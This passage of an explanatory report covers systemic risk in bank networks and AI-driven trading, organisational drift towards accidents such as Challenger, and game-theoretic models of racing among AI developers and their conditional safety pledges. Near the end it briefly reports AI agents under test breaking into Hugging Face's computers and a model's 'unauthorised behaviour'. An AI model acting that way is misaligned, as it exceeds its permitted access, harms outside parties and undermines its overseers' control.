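| 40 | Each of the other eight loses 5, and all survive | Each of the other two in the group loses 20, and both fail |
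| 96 | Each of the other eight loses 12, and all fail | Each of the other two in the group loses 48, and both fail |

With a loss of 40, the wide network saves two banks that would have failed in the small group. But all nine banks fail if the loss is 96, whereas six would have survived in separate groups. A network like this can absorb modest losses for years and look safer after each one, even though nobody can tell from those losses what a larger one would do.

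Diversification has the same weakness. Suppose each asset in the earlier two-bank example still had a 10 percent chance of a loss, but the loss was always 15. The diversified banks would then fail only 1 percent of the time. If the loss was always 30, they would fail 19 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as banks with one asset each. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013), a study of bank networks, found that diversification became harmful when only about 2 percent of shocks came from a distribution in which very large shocks are relatively common. It also found that when large shocks were possible, the network changed abruptly from safe to risky once it had enough links.

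These models leave out much of what banks do in a crisis, including fire sales, which can hurt firms with no direct link to the one that failed. They are more useful for explaining why a system can change suddenly than for estimating how close a real system is to such a change. The same caution applies when using them to study the contracts and investments that link AI companies.

### Trading systems that act alike

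*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines whether AI could make traders more alike. In its theoretical model, AI traders receive partly the same signal about an asset's value, and so make the same mistakes. Their predictions also affect prices, which affect later predictions. Using estimates from American investment records, Meng and Chen calculate that this could make losses in extreme events 18 to 54 percent larger.

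The size of that effect comes from the same formula as the fire-sale example, 1/(1 − *r*), with *r* between 0.15 and 0.35. The result is theoretical, and no one has observed and measured a crash of this kind. One of the main inputs, the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices, is estimated indirectly. In the model, traders who share a signal make prices more volatile, but they amplify losses only if there is also feedback. Meng and Chen accept that AI can improve markets when its use is moderate or the systems differ enough.

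*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models trade. More capable models tended to act more alike, including when they failed to correct a wrong price. An investor who switches to a better model may make better decisions and still add to everyone's risk, as the diversifying banks did. But simulated markets leave out much of what limits or encourages trading in real ones.

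Language models appear to copy others less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding test that financial professionals had taken earlier. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Information cascades affected at most 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. However, traders in a test like this receive different private information. Models that never copy one another could still all sell at once if they read the same news and interpret it the same way.

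## How organisations drift towards accidents

In a fire sale, one firm's sensible decision can hurt another within hours. Similar harm can develop more slowly inside a power station, a ferry company or a space agency, when a decision that makes sense in one department removes a protection that others rely on. Accident researchers have studied this for decades and still disagree about whether good management can prevent the resulting disasters.

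### Accidents that follow from a system's design

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument reading suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

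In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. The parts interact in complex ways, so small faults can combine into a failure that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, not because they are common.

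| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most factories | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power stations |

Universities are full of confusing interactions, but there is usually time to sort them out. In 2022, LDI funds were tightly coupled to the gilt market, because they had only hours to find cash that their owners needed a week or two to send.

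Psych Safety's summary of *Normal Accidents* retells the book's opening example. Someone misses a job interview after the coffee pot cracks, the car keys get locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, so none alone explains the missed interview.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one also makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also thought that complex faults require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He doubted that an organisation could have both.

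The dangerous links can also run between companies. In Louisiana in 1980, an oil rig on Lake Peigneur drilled into a salt mine beneath it, and the lake drained into the mine within seven hours, though nobody died. An encyclopaedia entry, also called *Normal Accidents*, reports that the rig and mine operators did not understand how their operations affected each other, and that each party afterwards blamed the others.

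Perrow's theory is better at identifying dangerous kinds of system than at predicting how often they will fail. Complexity and coupling are hard to measure, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed unexpectedly. The theory also does little to explain why one nuclear plant becomes more dangerous over time while another with the same design does not.

### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

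In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, an accident may happen.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overload. Both changes move work towards the accident boundary. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

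Backup protections make that boundary harder to see. Suppose a ferry company runs 1,000 voyages a year, and its crews make a dangerous mistake on one voyage in ten. Three independent checks each catch 99 percent of these mistakes.

| Checks still working | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Three | 10,000 years |
| Two | 100 years |
| One | 1 year |

A manager who drops one check saves money immediately and has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an accident. If a manager in another department then drops a second check, she moves the company from the second row to the third, though she may think she is moving it from the first to the second. Either decision alone would probably have done no harm for decades.

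Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to many decisions in different places. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship less stable. The ship was carrying overloaded trucks and too many passengers. Managers had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and were pressing crews to save time. The people making these decisions were trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

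He doubted that people in such cases keep every rule. Written instructions cannot cover everything that happens at work, so competent staff routinely depart from them to get the job done. Civil servants can even strike by following the rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, even if everyone else was breaking it too.

Rasmussen says that court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, show the same drift under pressure to cut costs. But these cases cannot show how often such pressure leads to disaster, because they leave out companies that cut costs for years without harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it is not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers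 built the pressures into it.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman studied why companies neglect work that prevents problems. They call the result a capability trap. An organisation can raise its output by working harder or by improving its equipment and methods, but only working harder has an immediate effect.

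Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on maintenance, and makes one unit per hour of production. If it stops maintaining its machines and spends all 40 hours on production, its weekly output rises from 30 units to 40. If neglect then reduces the machines' productivity by 5 percent a month, output stays above 30 units for five months and drops below that in the sixth. By then the team can't restore its maintenance without producing less still for a while.

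The delay also misleads the team's manager. She demanded more effort and saw output rise, but she may not know that her staff skipped maintenance to achieve it. When the machines start to fail, she may blame the staff and push harder, so they skip even more. Repenning and Sterman based their account on case studies of companies trying to improve quality and productivity. Applying it to rare disasters is an extrapolation, but the incentive to neglect maintenance should be even stronger there, since the consequences may not appear until the manager has moved to another job.

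### How NASA came to accept damaged joints

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept the gas in, but they did not seal properly in the unusual cold that morning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake, and that the actions investigators had called violations followed NASA's own rules. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises this argument from her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. According to the usual explanation, managers knowingly gambled, ignoring their engineers' warnings and breaking the rules about reporting safety concerns because NASA needed income from launching commercial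 satellites. Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct of this kind but changed her mind in the archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Her explanation starts almost ten years earlier. Engineers had predicted that the joints would suffer no damage in flight. When a booster came back damaged, they treated this as a sign of increased risk and looked for the cause. Each time, they found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and showed with tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate such damage. They then classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The boosters from the next flights often came back undamaged, and when damage appeared again, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

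Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers came to see the damage as routine, even though their own design did not allow for it. It might have alarmed them if it had appeared all at once, but it grew in small steps, and each step seemed reasonable given the one before.

Her account gives schedule pressure a different role from the usual story. Engineers knew that the joints were working but did not fully understand why. Long tests would have meant halting flights, which was hard to justify when the risk was officially considered acceptable. Following every procedure also reassured the engineers that their conclusion was right.

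People outside the group had little chance of correcting it. The Shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior managers could not study each one, so their reviews relied on the booster engineers' analysis. A reviewer could challenge a weak calculation but was unlikely to notice that the definition of acceptable damage had changed over several years.

### The night before the launch

The forecast of record cold led to an emergency telephone conference on 27 January between 34 people at three sites. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against a launch, something the company had never done before. But they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them and challenged the engineers unusually harshly. Thiokol's representatives then left the line to confer. The company's managers overruled the engineers and came back to recommend launching.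 The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites did not know this. The engineers were also unaware that those people had expected the launch to be stopped.

The engineers had enough data to make their case, although they said afterwards that they had not. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damage to the joints in question.

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
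|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. The pattern is much harder to see in the damaged flights alone, because some of them took place in warm weather. In *Challenger*, Cherry uses the case to teach students not to judge a trend from part of the data. His example comes from *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), in which Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the earlier flights that a launch at 31°F (−1°C) carried at least a 13 percent risk of catastrophic joint failure.

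### Did anyone know better?

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) found most of Vaughan's argument persuasive but thought she had not ruled out misconduct. People can follow procedures carefully while doing something they know is wrong, so their compliance does not show that they were sincere. He also noted that she had limited access to what happened at Thiokol, whose engineers may have been more worried before 1986 than her account suggests.

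In July 1985, six months before the Challenger disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the failure of a booster joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In a private discussion the night before the launch, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation. He recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that he was "really worried" about the seals as soon as he heard the weather forecast.

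Vaughan replies that all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the conference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The exception had said nothing because, under NASA's customs, it was not his place to speak.

Her explanation seems strongest for the years of gradual acceptance and for the NASA managers, who had strong reasons to avoid a fatal accident on live television. It is weaker for the Thiokol managers on the last night, who heard a clear warning from their own experts and set it aside. That was a serious failure of judgement even if they did not expect anyone to die.

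The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's view that the problem did not lie in a few individuals, since it happened 17 years after the Challenger accident, under different managers and with a different technical fault. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. This time it fatally damaged the wing. Vaughan notes that shortly after the accident the shuttle programme manager discounted foam as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it".

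### What a run of safe flights can prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, judged people's reasoning much more harshly than Vaughan did. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

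The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 solid rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might reduce this to slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk from the boosters alone would still be nearly 1 in 50. NASA had little interest in such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

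Managers took comfort instead from the Shuttle's own safe flights, which told them very little. Over its whole history the Shuttle flew 135 times and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the record before Challenger, is

(1 − 1/68)²⁴ ≈ 70%

At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 safe flights is almost 100 percent, compared with about 70 percent at a risk of 1 in 68. The 24 flights therefore raise the odds of the managers' figure over 1 in 68 by a factor of only about 1.4. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should then have been 59 percent confident in the managers' figure. Raising the odds by a factor of ten would have taken more than 150 safe flights, more than the Shuttle ever made. A single loss shifts the odds the other way by a factor of almost 1,500.

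NASA declared the Shuttle fully operational after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. If each flight had a 1 in 68 risk of failure, the chance of four safe flights in a row would be 94 percent.

The calculation assumes the risk stays the same, but success can increase it. Starbuck and Milliken argue in *CHALLENGER* (1988) that repeated success makes managers and engineers more confident, so they keep adjusting the system to make it cheaper or faster. This fine-tuning makes failure more likely and continues until something serious goes wrong.

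Suppose a flight starts with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and after each success the organisation makes a saving that raises the risk by a tenth of its current level. No single saving looks reckless. By the 45th flight the risk is about 1 in 15, and an accident is more likely than not to have happened. If the organisation had left the system alone, the chance of an accident by then would have been about 4 percent. An organisation lucky enough to complete 44 flights would have its longest record of success when it began its riskiest flight so far.

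This resembles the way good years lead to more borrowing, but organisations also have evidence that a count of successes leaves out, such as damage to a joint on a shuttle that landed safely. Feynman described how officials explained such damage away. On one flight, hot gas had burned into an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials said this showed a safety factor of three. He compared this with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack at all.

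He found the same habit in the Shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. NASA's original rule was that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to approve. When turbine blades cracked, it approved them for 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which the earliest crack had appeared. It could say that no blade had failed because it counted only complete fractures as failures, whereas American aviation regulators also counted cracks.

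### When a near miss looks like a success

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Suppose boosters with a sound design come back damaged on one flight in 20, boosters with a flawed design come back damaged on one flight in four, and an engineer thinks the design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If she sees damage on the next flight, she should be 83 percent sure that the design is flawed. If she records only that the crew came home, the same flight makes her slightly more confident that the design is sound.

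In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people make this mistake. Students, NASA employees and contractors read about a manager who had taken shortcuts on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either went smoothly, survived a flaw only because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way, or failed because of the flaw. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

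In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to take a risk with a Mars rover. All of them saw the same data on failures, but the researchers told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. The researchers attribute the riskier choices to a change in how dangerous the situation felt, which they distinguish from the calculated probability of failure.

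Some near misses make people more cautious rather than complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios that included hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and fewer when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Experiments like these are better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it is in a control room, because nobody's job or life depends on the answers.

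### Organisations that rarely have accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, young crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck, often at night, and serious accidents are uncommon.

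Findings from aircraft carriers challenge Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine central control with local freedom. In routine work, carrier crews follow a strict chain of command. When things get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. Crews train constantly and have several people watching for the same mistake.

High-reliability organisations also reward people for reporting problems. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm tell of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land bases until they found the tool, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him at a formal ceremony. Repenning and Sterman say prevention seldom gets this kind of credit.

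However, these organisations were under much less commercial pressure than a ferry company. The Navy does not lose customers when it stops flying for an afternoon, and air traffic controllers have no competitors. The studies show that people can run some complex and tightly coupled systems very safely, but not that a company could afford to do the same if its rivals did not. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, and some of those records may have been partly due to luck.

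Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a demanding test for Perrow's theory because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and many backup systems, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan reasoned that if the high-reliability researchers were right, he would find few serious close calls and good evidence that the military had learned from them.

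He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

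Backup systems caused some of the danger. The United States kept a bomber in the air near Thule Air Base, Greenland, partly to confirm that the early-warning radar there was still standing if commanders lost contact with it. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

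Sagan also found that the armed forces often hid or explained away such events instead of learning from them. He concluded that the history supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school, although studying it had made him more impressed by how few accidents had occurred. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident, and argued that the two schools were asking different questions. The close calls can support either side. An officer stopped the fighters at Volk Field before they took off, which may show that people can catch errors that nobody planned for, or only that he happened to get there in time.

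## Competition and safety among AI developers

The studies of aircraft carriers did not settle whether a company could afford to be so careful if its rivals were not. Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time, face this problem. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the developer has less reason to prevent it.

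Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. In most of them, competition can lead sensible people to take more risk, but the models differ on when this happens and what could prevent it.

### A race in which precautions cost time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

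A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability varies randomly among teams, between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting precautions seldom changes who wins.

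Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, this has two effects:

- its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it;
- in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by *ε*.

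A team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins. In a race between five evenly matched teams, each has a 20 percent chance of winning without cutting precautions, compared with 50 percent in a race between two. Each of the five therefore has less to lose by cutting precautions, but just as much to gain.

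No team in this example makes a mistake, yet every team would do better if they all took every precaution. With two teams, each can expect a payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both were fully careful. With five, each can expect 0.04 instead of 0.2.

### How much one careful team can do

A team that is more careful than its rival helps less than one might expect. Suppose one team raises its safety while the other stays at 0.5.

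| Careful team's safety | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 0.19 | 43% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 44% |

A team that takes every precaution loses seven times out of eight, so the world usually gets its rival's AI. The team would reduce the danger slightly more by choosing a safety level of about 0.83, where 1 means taking every precaution. This gives some support to developers who argue that they do more good by staying near the front than by dropping out. But even at its most effective, the careful team lowers the chance of disaster by only about 7 percentage points and gives up a quarter of its expected payoff.

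### Why knowing more can increase the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the cases where teams know only their own capability and where they know every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1.

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | All teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
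| Two teams, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it risks little by cutting precautions. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but if both teams are weak, the winner's AI is dangerous.

If every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits its safety level. A leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, because at any higher level a rival that takes no precautions could overtake it. When neither team knows that the race is close, neither lowers its safety level in response.

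The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If a small lead only improved a team's odds of winning, two teams that learned they were far apart might both compete less hard. Even in the original model, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, if teams do not much mind losing and capability matters little.

The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but several companies now sell powerful AI systems at once. If both teams released systems with a safety level of 0.5, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75 percent.

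### When both sides would suffer the disaster

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that competitors are no more likely to hold back when a disaster would ruin them too. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy wins everything, but if its AI fails, both states suffer equally.

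Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of working, the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and a failure would cost each state 1,000. The first state to deploy can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

The other state can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Going first is better by 70, although both states expect to lose. If the loss from a failure were 2,000 instead, the state that goes first would expect −330 and the other −400. Going first would still be better by 70, because both states share the loss from a failure and it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the range of prizes in which going first is better but both states expect to lose the "suicide region". With a loss of 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

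But the comparison takes for granted that one of the states will deploy. If neither does, each gets 0. If both try, and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect −165. These are one state's payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −200 |
| It tries to deploy | −130 | −165 |

This is a stag hunt. A state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 21 percent chance that its rival will wait too. If a failure would mean a loss of 2,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters if each state thinks the other might wait.

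A large enough prize turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI is worth 300, a state that deploys alone can expect to gain 30, so it wants to deploy even if it fully trusts its rival to wait.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster) would not slow the race unless it changed the rules. This seems too strong when the prize is small compared with the possible loss. Tan partly allows for this, since a state could wait if it could verify that its rival was far from ready.

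His model also explains why people who fear AI may hurry to build it. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of working but its rival's has only a 70 percent chance. Coming second now looks worse, at −300, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. Each state now needs to be about 40 percent sure that its rival will wait before it waits too, up from 21 percent. At least one state must be wrong about whose AI is safer, but neither can easily find out which.

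### Leaders and laggards

A competitor that is behind does not always rush. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. They treat highly hostile rivals as a separate case. Their result depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the one behind is. Tan's result depends on the winner taking everything and a disaster ruining both sides.

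*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people became less careful when they fell behind. Researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's progress, payoffs and previous choice. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

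That result fits the weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice* better than the patient laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so it provides little evidence about how willing people are to endanger outsiders. Volunteers playing an online game also have much less at stake than a company's directors.

Two firms may be able to slow down together without a law requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed, from a complete pause to a full race, and change it at any time. Once the most advanced AI is beyond what existing safety methods can handle, there is a risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are equally advanced, they pause if their AI is only slightly beyond that limit, but race if it is far beyond it.

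One reason may be that, in the model, each further step adds the same risk as the one before or less. If the first step past the safe point adds 10 percentage points of risk a year and the fifth adds only 2, a firm that has already taken four steps has less reason to stop than one that has taken none. This suggests that firms would find it easier to agree on a pause early than late.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises this work as finding that a low risk of disaster can keep firms racing forever, while a high risk rules this out. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer. Teams have less reason to cut precautions if they don't know how close their rivals are, but they also find it harder to keep an agreement if they can't tell whether their rivals are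 keeping it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three reasons firms rush. They value profits now more than profits later, part of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and they want to win. Only the last reason requires a competitor, so a company with no rivals could still move faster than the public would want.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies show that they take their rivals into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but they already made some allowance for competitors. The first, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI recklessly. In a footnote to version 2, Anthropic said it might lower its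 required safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has contained a clause about rivals since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also says it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

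Both policies contain conditional commitments, which are promises to be careful only if competitors are careful too. Anthropic's condition closely resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is only as careful as its lead allows.

Conditional commitments can lower everyone's standards even if nobody breaks a promise. Suppose four developers rate their safeguards at 10 on some scale. Three have promised to stay at 10 unless the least careful rival falls below 9, in which case they will stay at least one point above that rival. If the fourth drops to 4, the other three can drop to 5, which would lower the average from 10 to 4.75. OpenAI's condition about the risk of severe harm would help prevent such a fall, but OpenAI would judge whether the condition was met.

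Safety standards can also fall when no company is careless. Suppose two developers have promised to match each other's safeguards, but each underestimates the other's by 10 percent. This mistake is easy to make because a company sees all its own precautions but only some of its rival's. If both start with safeguards at a strength of 10, each cuts to 9 to match its estimate of the other, then to 8.1, and they keep cutting in this way. After seven rounds, their safeguards are less than half as strong as they were. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

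Conditional promises can also keep standards up, as in the repeated game described earlier, if companies can see what their rivals are doing and care about the danger that would follow from lower standards. It also helps if companies promise to raise their standards again when the careless company improves.

The number of companies matters too. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Whether one will always refuse is a prediction, but the condition does allow any one company to release the others from their promise by refusing.

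### The companies' own delays

Both companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026 without waiting for all their rivals. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In late September it paused the training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

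OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he said no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people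 intend), according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

These decisions show that a developer can stop even if its rivals don't, though competition may still limit how long it can stop. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

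The pause was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said they would make up for some of the lost time.

In a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. UNN attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. A company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors, so it would probably choose a shorter wait than it would want for everyone.

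In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous AI will still be six generations away when models begin to improve themselves. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while Amodei's legal proposal would add about a year to a year and a half.

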